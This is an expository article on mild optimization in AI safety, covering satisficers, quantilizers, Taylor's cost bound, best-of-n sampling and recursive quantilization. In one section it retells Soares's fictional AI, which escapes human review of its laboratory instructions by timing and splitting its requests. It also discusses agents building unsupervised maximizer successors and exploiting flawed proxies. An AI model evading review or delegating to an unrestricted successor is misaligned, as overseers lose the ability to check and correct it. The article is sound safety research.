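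A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine because that meets her threshold, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

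The case depends on Sally making each decision separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy, she could decide in advance to refuse the nine and would not need to change herself. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer choosing whole strategies would often behave as a maximizer already. Another reader pointed out that the two still differ, because when several strategies meet the threshold, the satisficer can choose among them by whatever rule it used before.

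"Want" is therefore too strong a word for most cases. A satisficer's danger depends on how often its search reaches "build a maximizer" before any other adequate plan. For an agent of modest ability, building an AI is much harder than buying pink paint. For an agent with a difficult task and access to its own code, building one might be the first adequate plan it finds. Another of Armstrong's readers worried that the satisficer may stop once it is satisfied, while the maximizer it built carries on without supervision.

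Arbital makes the weaker, more defensible claim that satisficing permits a maximizing step or successor but doesn't require one. It describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. An agent's way of deciding is reflectively consistent if the agent approves of it on examination, and reflectively stable if the agent would also keep it when free to modify itself or build a successor. A satisficer would accept another satisficer as its successor, but it may accept a maximizer just as readily. Maximizing is usually stable because switching to a milder rule would lower the agent's expected score.

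The same weakness affects the steps of the agent's own reasoning. A satisficer might choose the paint mixture with a subroutine that returns the highest-ranked one, and its rule for accepting plans doesn't forbid this. According to Arbital, a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if all its thinking runs on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize and it builds nothing that computes more than a pocket calculator does. Few useful agents could meet both conditions.

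Arbital describes the quantilizer as some progress, because it would not rewrite itself into a maximizer as readily as it would stay mild. If building a maximizer has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will build one with a probability of at most one in 100,000, however high the plan scores. This protection depends on the base distribution, which might be very different if the agent's own planner supplied it.

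An agent that delegates can also score as mild on the density ratio, the measure that defined mild search and mild choice. Suppose an undirected source would propose building a maximizer one time in 50. An agent that always chose this plan would make it only 50 times as likely, which is fairly mild by that measure, but the maximizer could then optimize without limit. Neither mild search nor mild choice therefore prevents extreme optimization through delegation, unless the measure also counts the second system's optimization, as Arbital recommends.

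### Recombination of harmless steps

Designers might respond by policing the agent's reasoning as well as its final choice. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argues that this can fail even if every step passes inspection. His example is a fictional AI trained to abandon any thought that leads towards deception.

The AI is sending instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. It notices that longer instructions cause longer delays and estimates a more than 1 per cent chance that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions. The AI cannot think about how to avoid review, because its training suppresses such thoughts, and its attempts to study the delays keep stalling.

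Another part of the AI notices the stalling and tries a general technique that has worked before. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, in which some nodes stand for the human operators and the edge weights reflect how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. It searches the graph by brute force and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen smaller requests first. The AI has found a way to avoid careful review without having a thought that would have counted as deceptive in its training.

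According to Soares, designers can't easily close this gap. The mechanism that detects deceptive thoughts has never operated on graphs, and making it do so might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic through networks. Translating problems into other forms is also part of general intelligence. He thinks the underlying problem is that deceiving the operators really would serve the AI's local goals, and that as the AI gets better at noticing useful facts, it gains more ways to discover this one.

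The story also applies to mildness. Designers might train the painting agent to drop any thought about pushing its score too far. The agent could still translate its task into an abstract allocation problem, solve that exactly with a routine it normally uses for scheduling, and translate the answer back. Each step is ordinary, but together they amount to an intense search. Soares sees delegation as an extreme case. An AI that decides it isn't clever enough and writes another AI may fail to copy its own restrictions, and a deception detector wouldn't catch this because the failure isn't a deceptive act.

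Soares calls his invented story fanciful. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, asked why the AI would turn to graph optimization when a more mundane way around the obstacle should be easier to find. Soares thought the question was fair. A more mundane route would arguably strengthen his conclusion, since the AI would need less search to find it.

It would also suggest that hard search is only part of the problem. Waiting for a weekday and sending small requests first is not an extreme plan, and a fairly mild search could find it. The story mainly shows that a detector for bad thoughts can do little when the bad result is useful and easy to reach. Intense search makes this worse by trying more combinations. In the story, the AI resorts to brute force partly because it recently received more computing power.

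Soares mentions two solutions. Designers could make it false that deception serves any of the AI's goals, so that however hard it thought about the question, it would always conclude that it shouldn't deceive anyone. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in ways that lead to deception, which he thinks would require a much deeper understanding of its mind than anyone now has. For mildness, the equivalent of the first solution would be an objective under which extreme plans gain nothing, but uncertainty makes such an objective hard to write, as the pink car example shows.

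Making mildness one of the agent's goals may be another way to prevent this. The AI in the story has only a set of reflexes against deception, and it uses its general problem-solving to work around them as if they were a fault. If it also had the *goal* of avoiding deception, it would use the same problem-solving to check whether its plans might mislead someone. An agent with the goal of staying mild could likewise check its own methods for hidden intense searches. We don't know whether training can reliably produce such a goal, or whether the agent would keep it when it conflicts with the task.

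### Whether only the final action matters

A different reply applies to all three routes. An agent can do harm only through its actions, because thoughts alone don't change the world. If a rule limits those actions tightly enough, it shouldn't matter how intensely the agent searched beforehand. For example, if an agent can only output one of five paint colours that its designers have already tested, the worst it can do is choose the worst colour.

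This reply is correct when the agent affects the world only through the output that the rule governs. It fails if the agent runs programs or sends messages while still thinking, or writes notes that influence its later decisions. It can also fail if people evaluate the plans. In one of Turner's examples, a group of people spends 5,000 years assessing a plan, and the plan contains a sequence of actions that impairs their judgement and makes them approve it. The plan has then affected the world before the agent has chosen anything. Wei Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving his own abilities, and that if he still wasn't sure he could evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it.

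The rule must also compare actions with a standard that the search can't influence, such as what careful people would do. If the rule only picks at random from the shortlist, premise 3 applies. The rule must also cover whole courses of action. In Soares's story, every message goes through the approved channel, and the deception lies in the messages' timing and order. If a rule allows each of 20 messages to be twice as likely as normal, the whole sequence can be about a million times as likely as normal.

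Finally, the designers need to know what each permitted action can lead to. This is easy when the agent is choosing among five paint colours, but much harder if it can write code, because running a program is a single action and the program might be a maximizer.

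## The quantilizer's safety guarantee and what it assumes

The quantilizer compares actions with its base distribution, a standard outside the agent's own shortlist. In her 2016 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, Jessica Taylor proved that this limits the harm a quantilizer can do, even harm that nobody thought to include in the score.

### The bound and its proof

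Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and takes them from the best down until their total base probability reaches *q*. Actions entirely above this cutoff get probability *p*(*a*)/*q*, an action that straddles it gets whatever probability is left, and actions below it get zero. In the earlier example with three outputs and *q* = 0.5, C had the highest score and got 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, while A straddled the cutoff and got the remaining 0.96. Taylor's definition breaks ties arbitrarily, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a version that divides the probability among tied actions in proportion to *p*.

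If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

E_Q[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) E_p[*c*]

So the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The designers only need to know that the average of *c* under the base distribution is low, not what *c* is.

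Suppose an action drawn from a trusted base distribution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 draws from the top-scoring hundredth of that distribution, so its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10. It reaches this limit if all the catastrophic actions are in the top hundredth, because one in ten of the actions there is then catastrophic. If catastrophes are equally common at every score, the quantilizer is no more dangerous than the base distribution.

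### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected score is at least as high as that of any other policy that keeps expected cost within 1/*q* times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function.

The proof first shows that any policy satisfying the constraint must keep each action's probability at or below *p*(*a*)/*q*. Suppose a policy exceeds this cap for some action *a*\*. If a cost function equals 1/*p*(*a*\*) for that action and zero for all others, the base distribution's expected cost is exactly 1, but the policy's is more than 1/*q*, which breaks the constraint. Under the cap, the policy with the highest expected score is the quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

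*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) contrasts the quantilizer with an agent that picks the single action with the best mix of high score and high base probability. That agent always chooses the same action, and all the hidden cost could lie in that action, so it is less cautious than it sounds. The quantilizer avoids this problem by randomizing over many actions.

"Best" here means best in the worst case, as if an adversary saw the policy and then decided which actions the harm would come from. Designers who know something about the source of the harm, for example that it mostly comes from large purchases, could use that knowledge to do better.

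### How small to make *q*

The bound also gives a way to choose *q*. Let *k* be the base distribution's expected hidden cost, in the same units as the score *U*. The quantilizer's true performance is then on average at least E_Q[*U*] − *k*/*q*. Suppose the scores of actions in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *k* = 0.001.

| *q* | Average score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed performance |
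|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | about 0 |

The guarantee is strongest at about *q* = 0.045. The best *q* is larger when the base distribution is less trustworthy. If *k* is 0.5 or more, the agent should simply imitate.

In practice the designers would see the average score but not the hidden cost, and the average score rises with each row of the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism of quantilization, comparing the acceptable level of risk to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the problem of how to estimate the expected error.

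### The assumptions

The proof works only if the hidden cost is non-negative. One can ensure this by defining the cost to count only the harm an action does compared with doing nothing. But then hidden benefits can't offset hidden harms, and the base distribution may have a higher cost than it appears to. If ordinary actions often have very large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer might multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

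Carey worked out how the guarantee changes if actions can also be better than their scores suggest. If the hidden benefit of any action is at most *b*, and *k* is now the average hidden harm minus hidden benefit, the guarantee falls by a further *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*. At *q* = 0.01, a possible benefit of 0.01 per action lowers the guarantee by 0.99, because small benefits in 99 per cent of actions could offset a large harm in the remaining one per cent when *k* is calculated. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

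The guarantee also assumes that the base distribution has a low expected cost. This is plausible for the actions of careful people, but much less so if the agent's own planner supplies the options.

The agent must then sample from that distribution faithfully. It doesn't have to list every action, because it can draw *N* actions and pick at random from the best *qN*. The total hidden cost of the draws averages *N* times the base distribution's expected cost. A random pick from the best *qN* has, on average, at most 1/(*qN*) of that total, so the same bound holds. But with *q* at one in a million, the agent needs at least a million draws for each decision. Its designers might replace the draws with a search for high-scoring actions, and then the proof would no longer apply.

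A learned model of human behaviour can also be wrong about rare actions. If people would take a harmful action once in a million decisions and the model generates it once in a thousand, the quantilizer starts from a risk 1,000 times higher than its designers think.

Finally, the cost must depend on the action and not on the agent's reasons for taking it. Suppose doctors give a strong drug only to the 5 per cent of patients whose tests show that they need it. The drug does these patients no harm but would badly harm anyone else. If a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 never sees the test results and gives this drug the highest score, it will prescribe it to everyone. The doctors' expected cost was zero, so the theorem's bound on the quantilizer's expected cost also seems to be zero, yet the quantilizer harms 95 per cent of its patients. The doctors avoided this harm because they knew the test results.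 Here the designers could give the quantilizer those results and a base distribution that depends on them, but people often act on information that nobody has recorded. A similar problem arises if an action's effects depend on what the agent does next. For example, renting a powerful server is safe for someone who will switch it off afterwards.

### Many decisions in a row

The factor of 1/*q* applies to one decision. If an agent quantilizes *T* decisions separately, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can rise by a factor of (1/*q*)^*T*. With *q* = 0.1, five decisions are enough for a factor of 100,000.

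For example, suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, is rewarded with their sum, and uses a uniform base distribution with *q* = 1/8. If it quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers will be at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64, so if all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base distribution's. If it quantilizes the pair as one decision, it picks from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, and its expected cost is 8 times the base distribution's.

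The obvious remedy is to quantilize once, over whole policies, but the agent then has to share a fixed amount of selection among all its decisions. If it spreads *q* = 0.1 evenly over 20 decisions, it can exclude only the worst 11 per cent of actions at each one, which is close to imitation. It can do better if only a few decisions matter. In a discussion called *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), one participant noted that 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, don't make a policy at the 99th percentile, and that they quickly lead somewhere the base distribution doesn't cover. The participant thought this might not be all bad, since nobody can cure cancer by doing only what people are already likely to do.

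Compounding is less of a problem when decisions don't affect one another and each has its own separate cost, because the total expected cost is still at most 1/*q* times the base distribution's. But the assumption that costs are separate can fail badly. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes each equally likely. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the record as a computer program. No single trade can be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet together the trades could form the code of a dangerous AI. Taylor didn't expect quantilizing each trade separately to produce this sequence.

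Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, and a companion essay, takes a middle course. Kosoy's setting is a finite Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and each action affects which state comes next. The score and the hidden penalty both depend on the state and add up over time, with later steps counting for less. Instead of limiting the density ratio of each action, Kosoy compares the share of time that the agent and a trusted reference policy spend in each state. The agent adopts the policy that maximizes

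average score − η × (largest ratio between the two shares)

where η is the limit on the reference policy's average hidden penalty. If the largest ratio is 10, the agent's average penalty is at most 10 times the reference policy's, however many decisions it makes. Suppose the reference policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in a harmful state, because getting there takes three choices that it makes one time in ten each. Separate quantilization with *q* = 0.1 could make all three choices certain and keep the agent in the harmful state nearly all the time. Under Kosoy's rule, a ratio of 10 would limit that share to 1 per cent.

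Kosoy also proved that an agent can compute an exact best policy of this kind in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. So this form of mildness is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization. But the trading example is still too large to compute. For the penalty to depend only on the state, each state would have to include the whole record of trades, and there are 2^1,000,000 possible records.

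Self-modification also limits how long the guarantee lasts. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The bound does not cover what the resulting agent does.

### The comparison with an optimizer limited to a few bits

In 2021 a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that a *q*-quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/*q*) bits. That is 6.6 bits when *q* is 0.01 and about 20 bits when *q* is one in a million.

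The argument is that a quantilizer and an optimizer limited to short strategies can each do about as well as the other. There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) strategies that an optimizer can write in at most *n* bits, so the best one makes up at least 2^−(*n*+1) of the total. If short strategies are common enough in the base distribution, a quantilizer with *q* a little below 2^−*n* will do at least as well as the optimizer. Conversely, a pseudorandom generator can list strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2^*n* of these will be in the top 2^−*n*, so the first will probably appear within a small multiple of 2^*n* entries. An optimizer needs only about *n* bits to give its position in the list, plus a fixed number to describe the generator. The critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure, pointing out that MIRI had already considered controlling AI by restricting its outputs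 and had not been satisfied with the idea.

But the argument shows only that the two agents get similar scores, not that they do similar harm. The harm depends on the options they select from. If the options are short computer programs, 20 bits of selection are plenty for picking out a dangerous one. If the options are the actions of careful people, and one in a trillion is disastrous, 20 bits can raise the risk to about one in a million at most. MIRI said that quantilization depends strongly on how one specifies the distribution. If the critic's optimizer had to choose from 2^*n* random draws from a trusted distribution, it would have a guarantee too, because it couldn't make any action more than 2^*n* times as likely. The critic is right that a small *q* provides no safety by itself.

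### Experiments with quantilizers and best-of-*n* sampling

Carey tested quantilization in 2019 on three simple control tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to travel forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score penalized this trick. People supplied the base distributions by playing 901, 3,835 and 380 rounds, respectively. Carey trained quantilizers to imitate the rounds with the highest proxy scores, and compared them with networks that imitated all the rounds and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

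The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them in each. The quantilizers compared much less well with plain imitation than the paper's abstract suggests. One of them, with *q* = 0.01, did substantially better than imitation in Hopper, but in the other two tasks they did somewhat worse. The theory would predict the reverse, because only Video Pinball met the theorem's condition that hidden effects are never positive. One reason may be too little data, since the top hundredth of 380 pinball games is about four games. In Hopper, leaning forwards also went with better performance among the human players, so selecting for the proxy also selected for the real goal. The experiments therefore support quantilization over maximizing a bad proxy, but they provide little support for choosing it over imitation.

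LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a very similar method, best-of-*n* sampling, is now routine with language models. It has the same limit on density ratios as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, so Taylor's cost bound applies to it too.

The benefit of best-of-*n* grows far more slowly than this bound. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the answers' true rewards follow a normal distribution, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations on average by choosing among *n* answers. The best of 100 averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 therefore adds at most 1.4 standard deviations of real quality, while the limit on expected hidden cost rises a hundredfold.

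A real judge is imperfect, so the true reward can also fall, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, as selection increases, the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold, and selecting beyond it distorts the model's output for no gain. In all four patterns the true reward changes direction at most once, so if it has risen and begun to fall, a larger *n* won't raise it again. However, finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward, and designers who had a good one could use it instead of the proxy.

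Whether best-of-*n* is close to optimal also depends on the measure used. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that the method is suboptimal for expected reward but close to optimal for win rate, the probability that its answer beats a competing one. The paper describes win rate as the more natural aim in many practical settings. Win rate is a poor measure of safety, however, because a disastrous answer counts as the same loss as one slightly worse than its competitor. Taylor's bound applies to expected cost, which depends on how severe the disaster is.

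## When the agent's own planner supplies the options

Suppose a quantilizer runs a coffee-making robot, and its base distribution consists of random motor commands. Nearly every action would just make the robot twitch, so *q* would have to be extremely small for the quantilizer to be likely to make coffee. People steering the robot with a joystick provide a much better base distribution. If they make coffee in half their attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 that imitates them accurately should succeed nearly every time.

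This works because people already know how to make coffee. If nobody knows how to do a task, such as curing a particular disease, the plans careful people would try may work as rarely as random motor commands make coffee. If one such plan in a trillion would work, a quantilizer would need *q* at about one in a trillion to pick a working plan reliably. It would have to draw about a trillion plans for each decision, and Taylor's bound would allow up to a trillion times the harm of the base distribution. Designers would therefore be tempted to have a planner produce the options and then apply the mild rule to them.

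### The bound with a planner in between

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under a trusted distribution, *s*(*a*) its probability under the planner, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer acts on it. Taylor's theorem still holds, but it now compares the quantilizer with the planner:

E_Q[*c*] ≤ (1/*q*) E_s[*c*]

The designers have no reason to think that a new planner's expected cost, E_s[*c*], is low, because its proposals have no track record. They trust careful people because there is a long record of what happens when people act in ordinary ways. If one of the planner's proposals in ten is catastrophic, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 may cause a catastrophe every time.

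The designers can repair the guarantee if they know how far the planner departs from the trusted distribution. Let *K* be the largest density ratio between the two, so that *s*(*a*) ≤ *Kp*(*a*) for every plan. The quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as the planner did, so

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *s*(*a*)/*q* ≤ (*K*/*q*)*p*(*a*)

Multiplying by the hidden cost, which is never negative, and adding over all plans gives

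E_Q[*c*] ≤ (*K*/*q*) E_p[*c*]

Suppose the planner draws 50 plans from the trusted distribution and proposes the one with the highest score. Then *K* is at most 50. With *q* = 0.1 and a trusted cost of 0.001, the bound is 0.5. Without the planner, it would be 0.01.

The agent can come close to this limit. Suppose the cost is the probability of a catastrophe, and catastrophic plans outscore all the others. The best of 50 draws is then catastrophic whenever any of the 50 is, which happens about 4.9 per cent of the time. The catastrophic proposals all fall in the planner's top tenth, so a quantilizer sampling from that tenth picks one about 49 per cent of the time.

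The agent could also do at least as well without this planner. According to Taylor's optimality theorem, a quantilizer that works directly on the trusted distribution with *q* = 0.002 has the same bound of 0.5 and an expected score at least as high. The planner doesn't save any effort either, because an agent that keeps the best of ten of its proposals has taken the best of 500 draws.

A planner is worth having only if it finds useful plans much more often than random draws would, so *K* must be large. Suppose useful plans have a trusted probability of one in a million, and the planner proposes one half the time. Then *K* is at least 500,000, and with *q* = 0.1 the bound is at least 5 million times the trusted cost. To guarantee a risk below 1 per cent, the designers would need catastrophes to have a trusted probability below 2 in a billion, more than 500 times rarer than useful plans. That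 may be true of some tasks. But careful people rarely cure diseases or cause catastrophes, and the guarantee depends on how much rarer the catastrophes are, if they are rarer at all.

### Why best-of-*n* has a density ratio of at most *n*

The limit of 50 in the example holds because best-of-*n* can return a plan only if at least one of the *n* draws produced it. Each draw produces plan *a* with probability *p*(*a*), so the probability that at least one does is at most *np*(*a*).

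Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-*n* returns a plan *a* when no two plans have the same score. Let *F*(*a*) be the probability that a random draw scores no higher than *a*, and *F*⁻(*a*) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-*n* returns *a* when all *n* draws score no higher than *a* but not all of them score lower, which has probability *F*(*a*)ⁿ − *F*⁻(*a*)ⁿ. Since *F*(*a*) − *F*⁻(*a*) = *p*(*a*), this equals *p*(*a*) times a sum of *n* terms, none larger than 1, so the probability is again at most *n* times *p*(*a*).

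The exact formula shows which plans become more likely. For a rare plan, the density ratio is about *nF*(*a*)ⁿ⁻¹. With *n* = 50, the ratio is nearly 50 for the top-scoring plan and about 31 for a plan at the 99th percentile. A plan at the 90th percentile becomes less likely than before, with a ratio of 0.29. Nearly all the increase therefore goes to the top few per cent of plans, where the most overrated ones also tend to be.

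The true ratio can be much lower than *n*. If there are only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the better one can't become more than twice as likely, however many draws the system makes. Beirami and colleagues proved that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n* is also only an upper bound. In this two-output example, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with *n*.

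*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that best-of-*n* returns only outputs that the original model produced, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws. If an exploit has a probability of one in 10,000 and always gets the highest score, the best of 50 draws will be the exploit about 0.5 per cent of the time, and the best of 10,000 draws about 63 per cent of the time.

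### Planners whose density ratio is unlimited or unknown

Best-of-*n* is unusual because its design limits *K*. Another planner might search a continuous space, such as all possible positions of a robot arm, and return only the best plan it finds. If the trusted distribution is spread smoothly over the space, it assigns probability zero to any exact position, but the planner assigns probability 1 to one position, so no finite *K* satisfies the inequality. Changing *q* doesn't help, because a quantilizer with only one option must return it.

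Carey proved more generally that if a policy gives any probability to an action that the human demonstrations never include, some hidden cost consistent with those demonstrations makes the policy's performance arbitrarily bad. The single plan may still be safe, but the trusted distribution's low cost is not evidence that it is.

The planner could add noise to its choice, which would make *K* finite. Suppose a plan is a number between 0 and 1, the trusted distribution is uniform, and the planner picks at random from an interval of width 0.01 around the best number. Then *K* is 100. But if a plan consists of 50 such numbers, *K* is 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰.

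If the planner is a trained language model, *K* is usually finite, because the model gives every permitted output some probability. But as Wahi notes, the original model may produce a behaviour so rarely that nobody could find it by sampling, and training can make it common. The size of the change to the planner may also be a poor guide to *K*. Wahi reports that in one case, a revised prompt raised the share of outputs that passed a judge's check on their reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The outputs had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but their precision in identifying defects had not changed.

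The designers can sometimes estimate what they need. If they can compute both *p*(*a*) and *s*(*a*) for any plan, they can draw plans from the planner and count how many exceed a chosen *K*. If the planner produces such plans with total probability δ, the quantilizer's chance of a catastrophe is at most

(*K*/*q*) E_p[*c*] + δ/*q*

If the designers draw 3,000 plans and none exceeds *K*, they can be 95 per cent confident that δ is below about 0.001, which adds 0.01 to the bound when *q* = 0.1. This calculation is easy when two language models each write a plan straight out. It is much harder if the planner rewrites its plans many times before proposing one, because *s*(*a*) then depends on all the ways the planner could have reached that plan.

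With a large *K*, the designers lose a guarantee and need another reason to trust the planner, but this doesn't show that the planner is dangerous. Wahi argues that distance from the starting distribution cannot rank methods by their vulnerability, because one method may move far in a direction where the score remains accurate, while another may move slightly and reach an exploit.

### Quantilizing every step of the planner

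One response is to make the planner mild too, by having it sample from the top fraction of candidates whenever it would have taken the top-ranked one.

The ratios multiply across steps, as they do across a series of decisions. A planner that builds a plan in ten steps, keeping the better half of the candidates each time, can make some plans 1,024 times as likely. With a trusted cost of 0.001 and a final *q* of 0.1, the bound is about 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability. If the planner instead divides a fixed amount of selection among its steps, each step is close to imitation, and the planner will rarely find the plans its designers wanted.

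As with separate decisions, compounding matters less if the steps don't affect one another, but engineers select step by step because the effects accumulate. In blockwise best-of-*n*, a language model writes several versions of a short block, keeps the best, and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an *n* ten times smaller. But with *n* = 5 and ten blocks, the density ratio of the whole text can reach 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

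Each step also needs its own base distribution. People leave records of what they did, but few records of which ideas they considered and in what order. It is also unclear what the expected harm of a single step would be, such as choosing which branch of a search to explore. The designers could use a random choice among branches as the base distribution, but this would have the same problem as the earlier example of the robot on the floor.

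### Recursive quantilization

If nobody can name a trusted distribution for a hard task, the agent might learn one. In 2018 Abram Demski proposed a way to do this, called recursive quantilization. The agent searches for a base distribution that fits people's feedback. Searching too hard could exploit flaws in the feedback, so the agent quantilizes this search as well. That requires a base distribution over base distributions, which the agent also has to learn, and so on without end. To keep this manageable, the agent would learn one general idea of how to do things acceptably and apply it at every level. It would begin with very broad assumptions, optimize very little, and ask people many questions.

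Demski thought the idea was fairly hopeless but worth exploring. He expected people to have trouble giving useful feedback even slightly above the level of plans. To judge a distribution over plans, they would need to see representative examples and check that the code producing them isn't cleverly pursuing some other goal.

A later post by Demski, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, gives a more definite version. The agent selects among question-answering systems, each of which can answer ordinary questions and propose both a base distribution over such systems and a rule for scoring them. People supply the first base distribution and scoring rule, and the agent uses them to quantilize. It then samples two of the resulting systems, takes the base distribution from one and the scoring rule from the other, and quantilizes again. It repeats this until another round makes no difference.

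Each round can multiply the risk by 1/*q*. If each round's output becomes the next round's base distribution, a risk of 0.001 with *q* = 0.1 is bounded by 0.01 after one round, 0.1 after two, and 1 after three. Demski considered whether each round might also get better at recognizing catastrophes, so that later rounds add less and less risk. For example, if the first round adds 0.01 and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 0.02. A commenter on the post suggested requiring something like this by stopping the process unless each new system halves the chance of catastrophe. But the earlier systems would have to estimate that chance, and one bad estimate could cause a catastrophe.

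Demski also doubted that people could supply a safe enough base distribution to start with. For every system that fits the feedback and has the values people want, there may be many equally coherent ones with different values. If the agent needs a very small *q* to find the good systems, catastrophic ones may make up more than *q* of the base distribution, in which case the bound exceeds 1 in the first round. A planner looking for rare useful plans has the same problem.

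The comment also proposes sampling only systems close to one that is already aligned, so that quantilization has to improve a good system instead of finding one from scratch. This would help if catastrophic changes are rare among small changes, but it is hard to define "small" in a way that makes them rare. A system might differ from its predecessor in just one answer, and that answer might lead to a later system with the opposite values. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for this project.

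### Using search to draw a fair sample

The responses so far try to limit how much the planner changes the distribution. An agent could instead use a powerful search to sample from a distribution that the search doesn't change. The top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution is fixed, but random draws almost never land in it when *q* is tiny. If a search quickly finds the options in that fraction and returns them in their original proportions, the agent is an ordinary quantilizer and Taylor's bound holds without any *K*.

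*Soft best-of-n* sampling draws *n* answers, divides each score by a constant, λ, and picks one answer by softmax. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that extra draws bring the result closer to a fixed distribution, with a KL divergence that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. With ordinary best-of-*n*, a million draws can make an answer a million times as likely as in a single draw. With the soft version, if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.5, no number of draws can make an answer more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

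Designers may also be able to correct a biased planner. Suppose the top millionth of a trusted distribution is 99 per cent sound plans and 1 per cent traps. A planner finds plans in this top millionth easily, but half of its proposals are traps, so an agent that picks among them at random acts on a trap half the time. The agent could instead accept each proposal with a probability proportional to *p*(*a*)/*s*(*a*). If the planner treats all sound plans alike and all traps alike, relative to their trusted probabilities, the agent accepts every sound plan and one trap in 99. Traps then make up 1 per cent of the plans it accepts, as they do in the trusted top millionth. The agent needs about two proposals for each plan it accepts, whereas drawing from the trusted distribution would take about a million draws. The rule uses only the two probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to know which plans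 are traps.

This correction fails if the planner never proposes some of the sound plans, because an acceptance rule can only choose among the plans it is given. So the designers need a limit on *p*(*a*)/*s*(*a*), the inverse of the ratio that defines *K*, for every plan in the top fraction. They also need to compute both probabilities, which is hard for the same reasons as before. A planner that returns only its single best plan is also useless for this purpose.

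An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how much it can help to choose evenly at random among good options. An agent moves around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent got a similar observed reward and a much higher true reward, though its true reward varied much more from run to run. With four goal tiles, an even choice among the five best-looking tiles would lead to the corrupt one a fifth of the time and give an average true reward of 0.72. If a planner had proposed only the best-looking tile, the corrupt tile would have been the agent's only option.

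### Fischer's random filter for an untrusted optimizer

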